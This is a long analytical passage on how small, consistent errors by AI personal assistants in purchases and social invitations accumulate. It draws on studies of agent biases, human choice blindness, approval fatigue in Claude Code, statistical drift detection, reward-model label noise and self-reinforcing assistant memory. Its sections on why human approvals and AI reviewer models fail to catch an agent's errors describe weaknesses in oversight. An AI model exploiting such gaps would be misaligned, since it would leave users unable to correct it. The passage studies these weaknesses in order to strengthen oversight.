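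Whether a steady preference for the top row causes a steady error for the principal depends on how the list is ordered. If the caterer's supplier lists its flour in random order, an assistant that tends to pick the top row will buy an expensive bag one week and a cheap one the next, so the overspending and underspending largely cancel. If the supplier lists its most expensive flour first, the caterer overspends on every order.

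Experiments suggest that newer models rely on position mainly when they have little else to base a choice on. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among ten data tools from short descriptions, listed in a new random order each time. In most of the simulated markets, these buying agents took the first tool in 8% to 25% of cases, where chance would give 10%. That rose to between 61% and 79% in markets where the sellers' own AI agents had copied one another's descriptions until the descriptions were nearly alike. On questions about Amazon products, the buying agents' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to what random choice would achieve.

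Researchers can easily mistake a strong position effect for no preference. If a test shows each of two products first half the time, an agent that always takes the first one will choose each product 50% of the time, just as an indifferent agent would. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) make this point in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, in an audit of seven models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, where the tendency to pick the first option persisted.

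### Preferences that models share

Other influences push agents in a more uniform direction. Buecheler and colleagues added single sentences to product listings, such as a claim that more than 10,000 customers had chosen the item, and then raised the price until the agent picked it only half the time. With six kinds of sentence, the agent chose the item at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price premium needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The caterer's assistant in the earlier example overspent by 1%. These errors are unlikely to cancel, because no seller adds a sentence that sends customers to a cheaper rival.

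Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran similar experiments on 17 models and asked 30 people to choose between the same pairs of products. A higher rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and made 14 of the 17 models between 30 and 80 points more likely. Most models also favored the cheaper product, and did so more strongly than people when the ratings were equal. The effect of order varied more between models. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it saw first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. The human sample was small, but the models differed from it by a wide margin.

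The most relevant result for Ruth came from six models that also received a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." With that sentence, price dominated their choices and the other attributes lost most of their influence. These sentences were blunter than anything Ruth would write about herself, and none said that the user was only slightly frugal, but the result still suggests how a small error could grow. If Ruth buys the cheaper of two presents 55% of the time, an assistant that correctly notes this preference but buys the cheaper one every time will get 45% of her presents wrong, all in the same direction.

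High ratings reflect what other customers liked, so an agent that relies on them is again choosing for an average person. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do better when they had evidence about the individual. Its 56 simulated users had more than 2,000 preferences in total, with clues scattered among much irrelevant activity in their chat histories and their browsing and order records. The agents had to order deliveries, choose shops and restaurants, and book travel. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed about 50% of the tasks.

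Chen and colleagues found that most of the failures they examined in two DeepSeek models came from missing or ignoring the user's preferences. The agents often chose a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user. Telling agents the user's actual preferences raised the average only to 51% for Claude models and 53% for DeepSeek models, so much of the problem lies in applying preferences rather than inferring them. The agents did worse on tasks where they had to notice missing information and ask the user or look it up. Claude models averaged 27% on those tasks, compared with 46% on ordinary ones.

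Models also share preferences for certain sources. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers and let them search the live web. To rule out position effects, they reran each list of results until every item had appeared in every position. They compared only items that met the same requirements. All 12 models favored Walmart, and 10 favored Booking.com. For 10 of the 12 most common sources, no model favored the source while another avoided it. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

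Song and colleagues then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a favored source and the better one from a disfavored source, agents that picked just one of the two typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. With the sources reversed, they did so only 2% of the time. Between neutral sources the figure was 19%, a rough indication of how often agents choose worse items for other reasons.

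Unlike position effects, this preference weakened with simple remedies: hiding the source, supplying missing details about the items, or telling the agent not to rely on preconceptions about a site. Without such a remedy, an assistant that uses one of these models will probably keep sending its user to the same few retailers. Switching to another company's model may not help, and the same retailers gain from many people's assistants at once.

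### When a preference leaves the choice open

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle what a person wants, so the model's defaults determine its answer. One task in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* gave models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks opera first, then films, concerts and museums. The ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer opera and a museum or a film and a concert. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, usually without mentioning that they had made an assumption. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had twenty.

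Some people choose like that. For everyone else, the rule errs in a consistent direction, because it always gives up any number of good things for a single better one. An assistant that planned Ruth's free time this way might keep a whole weekend clear for her favorite event and turn down several smaller invitations, and her ranking would seem to justify every refusal.

The models failed in different ways on another task, in which they had to work out from a set of comparisons whether one item ranked above another. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, then A ranks above C, but without such a chain the question can't be answered. Claude and Gemini often answered anyway, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often gave up too early and missed chains that existed. Offering "not enough information" as an explicit option helped Gemini identify the unanswerable cases, but it also led Claude to choose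 that option for answerable ones. An instruction to ask whenever in doubt could therefore make one assistant more careful but cause another to annoy the user with unnecessary questions.

### Evidence that errors are mostly noise

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 attempt the same tasks repeatedly, including science questions and software problems. They then split the error into two parts:

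Error = bias² + variance

When a model attempts a task repeatedly, bias is its average error and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error to get a score they call incoherence. The score is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes vary around the right answer. On every kind of task they tested, incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors were not reliably more consistent.

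If value inference works the same way, much of an assistant's error should cancel, but a high incoherence score doesn't rule out a large drift. The caterer's assistant would have an incoherence of 0.99 on single purchases, even though bias causes nearly all of her overspending over a year. Incoherence is measured one decision at a time, so we can infer little from it about a year's total error unless we also know how many decisions were made.

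The score can also mislead in the opposite direction. Hägele and colleagues measure bias separately for each task, so a model that always overestimates the answer to one question and always underestimates the answer to the next would count as biased on both. In a running total, these two errors would cancel. The bias that matters for drift is the average error across different decisions, which their measure doesn't record.

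The tasks also may not represent value inference. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs well-defined targets, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test. A science question has the same answer whoever asks it, so training can move a model's default toward that answer for everyone. Whether to go to a leaving party depends on the person, so a default that suits one person is wrong for another, and it will be wrong for that person again next week. Variance also dominated most clearly on long tasks, whereas most of Ruth's decisions are short.

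VitaBench 2.0 gives a rough idea of how consistent errors are on tasks about preferences, because Chen and colleagues had each agent try every task four times. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded all four times on 34% of the tasks, failed all four times on another 34%, and had mixed results on the rest. About two-thirds of its failures therefore came from tasks it never got right. Chen and colleagues set the models to vary as little as possible between attempts, which inflates this share. Also, an agent that fails a task four times may make a different mistake each time. Still, the result gives no sign that errors about preferences are mostly random.

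Reducing noise can make a small bias worse. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts makes errors less incoherent, as statistical theory predicts. Suppose Ruth would accept half of a certain kind of borderline invitation, and her assistant accepts each one with a probability of 45%. If the assistant instead makes 11 independent attempts at each decision and follows the majority, it accepts 37%. With 101 attempts, it accepts about 16%. Its decisions become more consistent, but following the majority amplifies its slight lean toward refusing and moves it further from the half that Ruth would accept.

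### Which errors should cancel

Whether errors cancel out depends mostly on how long their causes last. If an assistant would have chosen differently on another attempt, the cause of the error is gone by the next decision. Over a year of small, separate choices, such errors should largely cancel out, although one bad irreversible choice can still do lasting harm. Errors from position effects, where a product's place in a list influences the assistant's choice, should also largely cancel out if shops list products in an order unrelated to what the principal cares about.

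Shrinkage toward a default lasts as long as the assistant keeps the same picture of the person it acts for, so its effects should add up. The effects of treating a mild preference as a strict rule, favoring certain retailers and believing sellers' claims should also add up, unless someone corrects these errors or a new model replaces the old one. A mistaken note in the assistant's memory can also keep an error going. The caterer may have little to worry about if her tastes in flour are ordinary and her supplier lists its products in no particular order, but a customer with unusual tastes who buys from shops that sort products by profit has much more to worry about.

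There is better evidence that assistants' errors share directions than there is about how those errors affect people's lives. None of these experiments shows that assistants make people more frugal or less sociable in general. On the shrinkage account, Ruth loses evenings because she is more sociable than the default, and a customer of the same company who is more solitary than the default would get more invitations than he wanted. None of the experiments followed a real person through hundreds of delegated decisions. Accuracy scores and pass rates can't show how errors accumulate, because they count an evening too many and an evening too few as the same mistake. To measure drift, researchers would need to record the direction of each error and add up the errors separately for each person.

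## What a person notices, and what a review of the record can detect

Ruth could stop the drift early if she noticed, on the day, that a coffee had replaced a dinner and that she minded. Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this skill by secretly giving people something other than what they had just chosen. Most people don't notice, even when the difference is large.

### Missing a swapped choice

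Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26%. People did no better when the two faces looked less alike. They explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

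The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) describes a version with jam and tea, in which people tasted or smelled two samples and chose one. The experimenters switched the contents before people tried their choice again and explained it. People noticed at most a third of the switches, and at most half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

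In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to judgements of AI output. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. For half of the pairs, they then saw their chosen answer again and wrote a justification for it. In four of these ten cases, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as their choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One person picked an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the page then showed the answer that called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

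People probably took in more than the 91% miss rate suggests. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant's written justification mentioned it, and the page had no question about whether the answer shown was the one they had picked. In about a third of the swaps, the justification fitted the participant's original answer, so some memory of it had survived. When a questionnaire at the end is included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people described the trick afterwards without having flagged any. But a principal who half-notices an error and says nothing gets the same result as one who misses it.

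Judging unfamiliar text also differs from living with a choice. Wu's participants had nothing at stake, and many of their preferences must have been weak, because they agreed with earlier raters of the same answers only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ruth knows what an evening with Tomasz is like and has to live with the result, which should make her more alert. But the people in these experiments had made the choice themselves moments earlier, so they could compare the result with what they chose. Ruth never chose between dinner and coffee. She reads that the assistant has arranged a coffee, and she can judge how it went but not how dinner would have gone.

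Johansson and colleagues observed that people who caught one swap became suspicious and watched more closely, so the researchers also calculated detection rates without the rounds that followed. A single embarrassing mistake early on might therefore help Ruth by prompting her to watch more closely, a warning she would not get from an assistant whose errors are all small.

These experiments used sudden swaps, whereas Ruth's life changes gradually. Whether people are worse at noticing gradual change than sudden change is less certain than it once seemed. Writers on gradual change often cite *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a 2009 paper in which Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported that people accept other people's unethical behavior more readily when it gets worse in small steps. That result is no longer safe to use. In a 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, the site where Gino's co-authors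 record the status of their joint work, Bazerman said that a direct replication of a representative study did not confirm the original results and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. Ruth's case doesn't depend on the result, since people miss plenty of sudden changes too.

### Supervision after months of use

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.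 A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This works well for errors that look wrong at the time. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply a correction or missing technical context, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, which Anthropic acknowledges makes software unusually easy to supervise. Ruth has no similar way to check whether an invitation should have been declined. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

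She also has less chance to undo a mistake. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, and gave emailing a customer as its example. Ruth's assistant affects her friendships mostly by sending messages.

People who still approve every action may hardly read what they are approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users grant 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence that they aren't reading. Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 testers did coding work and, partway through, saw one request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already dealt with 50 or more requests.

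Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing human approval with automatic checks. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if approving becomes a habit, and a dangerous command should be much easier to spot than a dinner changed to a coffee.

Users are much more critical of plans. They reject 39% of the proposals in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval before starting. This rate is not directly comparable with the rate for single commands, because a plan contains more to disagree with and users see fewer of them. Still, the difference suggests that Ruth would respond differently to a proposal about her whole year, and might immediately reject a plan to have forty fewer dinners even if she would let forty coffees pass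 one by one.

### How many decisions a review needs

No one wrote such a plan for Ruth's year, so someone would have to find the pattern in the record. The caterer's purchases show how long a record this takes. Her assistant overspends by an average of $0.20 per purchase (the bias, b), with noise of standard deviation s = $2. Suppose a reviewer works out how far the assistant's spending on each of N purchases was above or below the right amount, then averages these errors. The judgement of the right amount is the reference standard, which we assume for now is perfect.

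Even an unbiased assistant would rarely have an average error of exactly zero. Its average would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of s/√N. If the reviewer raises the alarm only when the average is more than 1.645 of these standard deviations above zero, an unbiased assistant will set off a false alarm 5% of the time. For the reviewer to catch a real bias 80% of the time, the bias must be another 0.84 standard deviations above that line, or about 2.49 in total. Setting b equal to 2.49s/√N and solving for N gives

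N ≈ 6.2(s/b)²

The total bias matches the typical noise after (s/b)² decisions, and a reviewer needs about six times as many decisions to detect it reliably. For the caterer, the reviewer needs 618 purchases, or about three weeks of ordering.

| Bias per purchase | Purchases needed | Time at 10,000 a year | Overspending by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 99 | 4 days | $49 |
| $0.20 | 618 | 3 weeks | $124 |
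| $0.05 | 9,900 | 1 year | $495 |
| $0.02 | 61,800 | 6 years | $1,237 |

A smaller bias causes a larger total loss before anyone detects it. A bias one-tenth as large causes a tenth of the loss per purchase but takes a hundred times as many purchases to detect, so the total loss is ten times as large. This total is about 6.2s²/b.

The two-cent bias takes six years to cost $1,237, however. Over a single year, a medium-sized bias does the most harm, because larger ones are detected sooner and smaller ones add up to less. If the reviewer checks all 10,000 purchases, the largest bias with at least a one-in-five chance of going undetected is about five cents, which adds up to $497. If the reviewer checks a random 1% of them, a bias of about 50 cents has the same chance of going undetected, and it adds up to about $4,970, ten times as much.

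Reviewing also takes time. If the caterer needs a minute per purchase and values her time at $20 an hour, checking 618 purchases takes about $206 worth of her time and uncovers an error that would cost her $2,000 a year. Finding the two-cent bias would take more than $20,000 worth of her time and save her $200 a year, so it isn't worth doing.

These numbers assume that errors are independent. If the assistant's errors come in runs, with a correlation of 0.9 between each error and the next, the reviewer needs 19 times as many purchases, or about 11,700 for the twenty-cent bias. A lasting misunderstanding of this one caterer acts as a bias, so a review of her purchases can detect it as it would any other bias.

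Ruth has fewer decisions than the caterer, and they are less finely graded. Suppose she gets three invitations a week and the assistant handles 90% of them as she would want, wrongly declining 7% and wrongly accepting 3%. She then loses a net four evenings out for every hundred invitations. By the same formula, a reviewer would need about 380 invitations to detect the bias reliably, which would take almost two and a half years. By then she would have lost a net total of about 15 evenings out. If most of those were with the same few people, the review would come too late for some of the friendships even if it detected the bias.

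### Keeping a running tally

A reviewer who uses a fixed sample has to decide when to test. If the caterer tested every batch of 618 purchases, she would run 16 tests a year and have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the assistant were unbiased. A bias might also begin halfway through a batch, perhaps after the developer updated the model, and the purchases made before the update would make it harder to detect.

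The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954 that avoids both problems, the cumulative-sum test. The caterer keeps a tally that starts at zero. After every purchase she adds the error and subtracts a fixed allowance, usually half the bias she wants to catch, which here is ten cents. If the result is below zero, she resets the tally to zero. If C is the tally, x the latest error and k the allowance, then

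new C = max(0, old C + x − k)

She investigates when the tally passes a limit. With an unbiased assistant, each purchase lowers the tally by ten cents on average, so it keeps returning to zero. With a bias of twenty cents, it rises by ten cents on average and eventually reaches the limit. Without the reset to zero, months of underspending could build up a credit that would hide a later fault.

With a limit of $78, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 10,000 purchases, or one a year. The caterer would catch a bias of twenty cents an average of about 600 purchases after it began. This is about as fast as with the fixed sample, and she doesn't have to guess the starting date.

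A tiny bias is still hard to detect with the tally. With a bias of two cents, each purchase still lowers the tally by eight cents on average, so the tally reaches the limit only by chance, after about 6,400 purchases. The owner could hardly tell that alarm from the false alarm she expects every 10,000 purchases. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive to small biases, but it would need a higher limit to avoid frequent false alarms and would respond more slowly to large biases.

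### Why economists expect a long record to help

Factories use tests like Page's to check machines. The economist Roy Radner applied a similar idea to people and reached a more hopeful conclusion about long series of decisions. An employer can't tell from one bad result whether a worker was lazy or unlucky, but luck averages out over many results. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, modeled an employer who sees only whether each task succeeds, while the worker's effort determines the chance of success. The employer pays a constant wage for a set number of tasks, R, and then counts the successes. If the total falls below a quota, both sides spend a penalty period on the poorer terms they would have accepted for a single task, and then the reviews start again.

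The quota is the number of successes that proper effort would produce on average, minus a margin for bad luck. Radner lets this margin grow faster than √R but more slowly than R. Suppose that proper effort succeeds 80% of the time. Over 100 tasks, luck typically moves the count by about 4, so with a margin of 6 a good worker still fails about one review in 20, and a worker who succeeds only 75% of the time will probably pass. Over 10,000 tasks, luck moves the count by about 40. The employer can then set a margin of 200, which is 2% of the tasks instead of 6%, and a good worker will almost never fail, while the one who succeeds 75% of the time almost always will. Radner proved that if both sides care enough about the future, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to the result they would get if the employer could see the worker's effort.

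Some of this advantage disappears when the employer has to punish a self-interested worker. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) show that when the parties are patient, an employer gains little by saving up results for a private review instead of responding openly in every period. Pooling results measures performance more precisely but requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects nearly cancel. Ruth's assistant is not trying to get away with anything, so she can correct it without punishing it and should keep more of the benefit of pooling.

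Radner's theorem does not directly cover Ruth's case because it assumes that conditions vary independently from one task to the next. Radner warns that his analysis would not generally work if the worker learned something at the outset that continued to matter throughout, and an assistant's first impression of Ruth can matter for years.

Another approach limits what an agent can do in total, so that nobody needs to judge each decision. Two people might repeatedly have to choose together between two options, sometimes caring strongly about the choice and sometimes only slightly. With only one choice to make, each would claim to care strongly in order to get their way. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, published in 2007, solve this by linking many such choices and giving each person a fixed number of claims. If people care strongly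 half the time, each may claim to care strongly in exactly half of the cases. A false claim on one choice then uses up a claim that would be worth more on another, so each person does best by being as honest as the limit allows.

A person will sometimes have to make a false claim to meet the budget, because they may happen to care strongly about 54 choices out of 100. But the share of such cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of choices, so it falls about tenfold between 100 choices and 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate honesty but confirms that the theorem holds.

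A budget can also control bias. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, studies a principal who caps the average of an agent's actions and lets the agent trade one action off against another. Such a cap may be exactly optimal when the agent's bias is constant. More generally, caps achieve nearly the best possible result when there are many independent decisions. The caterer could give her assistant $200,000 for the year's 10,000 purchases. It might still buy flour that was too good and napkins that were too cheap, but it could not overspend in total, and she would not have to review any receipts. Ruth's minimum of six invitations a month works the same way.

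### When the reviewer shares the bias

The caterer's budget works only if $200,000 is the right amount. If she sets it 1% too high, at $202,000, the assistant can overspend by twenty cents on every purchase and stay within it. Radner's employer has to know how often proper effort succeeds, and Jackson and Sonnenschein have to know how often people care strongly. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) point out in *Linking Mechanisms* that setting the correct quota requires precise knowledge of the environment. A later version, *Quota Mechanisms*, measures how sensitive quotas are to a wrong estimate and gives the example of a mandatory grading curve. A teacher who must fail a tenth of every class will fail some good students in a strong year.

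A review of individual decisions also needs a reference standard, in this case the reviewer's judgement. Random errors in that judgement only make the review longer. If they are as large as the assistant's, the variance doubles and the reviewer needs about 1,240 purchases instead of 618. Bias in the reviewer's judgement does more harm, because the review can measure only the difference between the assistant's bias and the reviewer's.

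Suppose the reviewer also has slightly expensive taste and thinks the right amount is fifteen cents higher than it is. The assistant then seems to overspend by only five cents. Detecting this takes about 9,900 purchases, and by then the caterer has lost almost $2,000 instead of $124. If the assistant then corrects the five cents, the reviewer will be satisfied, but the other fifteen will keep costing the caterer $1,500 a year. If the reviewer's bias is the full twenty cents, the review will never detect the overspending, however many purchases it covers. More purchases make the review more precise, but the loss grows in proportion to the number of purchases.

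A second AI model used as a cheap reviewer may well share the assistant's bias. All twelve models that Song and colleagues tested favored Walmart, so one of them would be a poor check on another that kept shopping there. A model may also give up its own view too easily. Wu had fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose between two answers, then told each one, without giving a reason, that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. The median switching rate was 91% across the thirteen models with usable results. Newer models may be firmer, and Wu did not test models reviewing another agent's decisions, but a reviewer that switched this readily could not be trusted to disagree with an assistant that argued confidently for its choice.

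Similar problems can arise while developers are training an assistant. They often use a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from pairs in which people marked the better one. Errors in those labels can then distort the scores used to train the assistant. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 such pairs after randomly swapping some of the labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller of the two models Wu used lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on new pairs, a drop unlikely to prompt an investigation. Yet on about 11% of the pairs, it favored a different answer than a model trained on the original labels did. Most of these changes canceled out in the accuracy score because some turned right choices into wrong ones and others did the opposite.

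Wu could reliably detect the 10% corruption by training several models and comparing their verdicts statistically. Comparing one corrupted model with one clean model revealed the difference in 64% of attempts. Wu notes that in ordinary use, developers have neither several trained models nor a reference they know is clean.

Swapping labels did more damage in close calls. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the two answers were most nearly equal, the model reversed 40% of its verdicts, compared with 23% when Wu swapped labels in the clearest cases. People are probably least likely to notice a wrong label in the close cases.

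Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the training labels were wrong, the selected answers were no better than random ones, as judged by the clean model. But the corrupted model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. These were small models trained on one dataset, and the larger of the two tolerated about twice as many wrong labels before its signal halved. The errors were also random, whereas a reviewer who shares an assistant's bias makes errors in the same direction. But labeling mistakes do reach real datasets. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers, that changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's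 release.

A person can get an independent standard by making some of the decisions herself, without seeing what the assistant would have done. The caterer might place one order in ten, chosen at random, while the assistant records what it would have bought. She would have 618 comparisons after about seven and a half months. By then the assistant would have overspent by about $1,110 on the orders it placed. If Ruth decided one invitation in ten herself, she would need about 24 years to collect enough comparisons.

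Ruth would do better to check a total against a target she set before the assistant started. Suppose she wrote down that she wanted about 100 evenings out a year, and the assistant's choices give her an average of 80. If evenings out vary from year to year about as much as independent random events do, she would have roughly a 65% chance of detecting the shortfall after one year and a 90% chance after two, with the same 5% risk of a false alarm. She would not need to judge any particular dinner, but the check works only if she still wants as many evenings out as she did at the start. A low count would give her a reason to ask how many invitations the assistant had declined, though it would not prove that the assistant was responsible, because friends also move away or have children.

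## When an assistant's past decisions become evidence about the person

Ruth's calendar is the obvious place to look for evidence of how sociable she is. When she set up the assistant, she had made every refusal on the calendar herself. After a year of delegating, the assistant has made most of them, and a calendar doesn't usually show who declined an invitation.

An assistant that treats its own past decisions as evidence about a person can make a single misreading grow. Ruth refuses three dinners in a busy March, and the assistant overestimates how much she likes staying in. In April it declines Tomasz's invitation on her behalf, and that refusal is saved in her calendar and sent messages alongside the ones she wrote herself. When the assistant next estimates what she likes, it counts four refusals instead of three and becomes more confident. It then declines more readily in May, which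 adds to the apparent evidence for its original mistake.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the general pattern as a feedback loop. An agent's decisions determine what goes into its memory, and its memory shapes later decisions, so one bad entry can affect many of them.

### Ten refusals that Ruth never made

Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities: Ruth is outgoing and would accept 60% of invitations, or she is quiet and would accept 40%. Ruth is actually outgoing, but the assistant starts out thinking that both are equally likely. A quiet Ruth would refuse 60% of invitations and an outgoing Ruth would refuse 40%, so by Bayes' rule each refusal multiplies the odds that she is quiet by 60/40, or 1.5. Each acceptance divides them by 1.5.

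After Ruth's three refusals in March, the odds that she is quiet are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. The assistant has reasoned correctly from evidence that happened to be misleading. It then takes over her invitations and declines the next ten, because a quiet Ruth would refuse more often than not.

| Evidence the assistant counts | Odds that Ruth is quiet | Probability |
|---|---|---|
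| Ruth's three refusals | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Those and five of its own | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| Those and ten of its own | 195 to 1 | 99.5% |

The assistant has learned nothing about Ruth since March, yet it is now almost certain of its view of her. In March, three acceptances from her would have brought the odds back to even. It would now take thirteen, and she rarely answers invitations herself any more.

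The problem would remain even if the assistant acted less rigidly, accepting invitations at random at the rate it expects of Ruth and updating its view after each one. In the long run it would still become nearly certain, with a 77% chance of concluding that she is quiet and a 23% chance of concluding that she is outgoing.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of mistake a self-delusion. Their example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model has to choose without that knowledge, it picks a box at random. But in all its records the chosen box held the prize, so whichever box it picks, it becomes certain that the prize is inside.

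The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, something it imposed on the situation, rather than as a clue to how things already were. Let θ be what Ruth is like, a the assistant's action and o what happens afterwards. The two ways of updating are

Counting the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

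The second formula leaves out the middle term of the first, the probability that a Ruth of this kind would have acted this way, because Ruth didn't act. The assistant can still learn from what happens next, such as her reaction.

Her reactions would be better evidence than her calendar. Suppose an outgoing Ruth would object to 5% of the refusals the assistant makes for her, and a quiet Ruth to 1%. One objection would then cut the odds that she is quiet from 3.4 (a probability of 77%) to about 0.7 (40%). Her silence is slight evidence that she is quiet. Ten refusals that she let pass should count about as much as one refusal of her own, but the deluded assistant counts them as ten. If neither Ruth would notice the refusals, and so neither would object, silence is no evidence. The assistant would then stay at 77%, which is still wrong but no longer getting worse.

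To reason this way, an assistant has to know which entries in the record are its own. *HabitusMem* (2026), which treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user's current preferences, lists statements, choices, corrections and requests as the kinds of interaction that reveal them. All of these come from the user. A note such as "usually declines weeknight dinners" loses the distinction because it doesn't record who declined. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "provenance" to mean a record of where a stored item came from, when, and what processing produced it. Across the 435 works it surveyed, researchers focused more on storing and retrieving such items than on governing or undoing them.

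### How the default takes over

In the example so far, one assistant becomes more and more certain. The result is different if the assistant periodically forms a new view from a recent part of the record, as it might if its memory is limited. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a chain of such learners in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Each learner hears sentences from the previous learner, infers a language from them, and produces sentences for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, a set of expectations about which languages are likely, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the sentences it hears.

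Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a language at random, in proportion to its probability given the evidence, the chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals the probability the learners gave it before hearing anything. The first speaker's language and the number of sentences each learner hears don't change this result, although more sentences slow the convergence.

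For Ruth, the learners could be an assistant that starts afresh each month. Suppose its prior is that 60% of people are quiet. It reads the last month's 12 decisions, settles on one of the two pictures of Ruth in proportion to their probabilities, and accepts invitations at the corresponding rate. If last month's decisions came from the outgoing picture, it has a 39.5% chance of switching to the quiet one. The chance of switching the other way is 26.4%. Griffiths and Kalish give the long-run share for a chain with two options, which here is

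39.5 / (39.5 + 26.4) = 60%

This is again the prior, and the assistant converges on it quickly. In the first month, when the assistant reads decisions that Ruth made herself, it has a 60% chance of treating her as outgoing. By the third month, the chance falls to 42%. By then, it has a 38% chance of treating a customer who really is quiet as outgoing, so it hardly distinguishes between the two.

The result depends on conditions that real assistants only partly meet. One is that all the learners share a prior and a method. This is roughly true of a single model reading its own records over months, until an update replaces it.

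Sampling is less realistic, because an assistant normally acts on its best guess. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners choose the most probable language, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information passes between learners. In the monthly example, always choosing the more probable picture would raise the long-run share of quiet months from 60% to 68%, so the assistant would exaggerate its default.

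The chain must also be able to leave any state it enters. If the assistant declines everything once it thinks Ruth is quiet, the next month's record will contain only refusals, and the assistant will never change its mind. Griffiths and Kalish call a state like this a sink. A chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, and which one depends on where it started, so a bad first month could permanently fix the assistant's view of Ruth.

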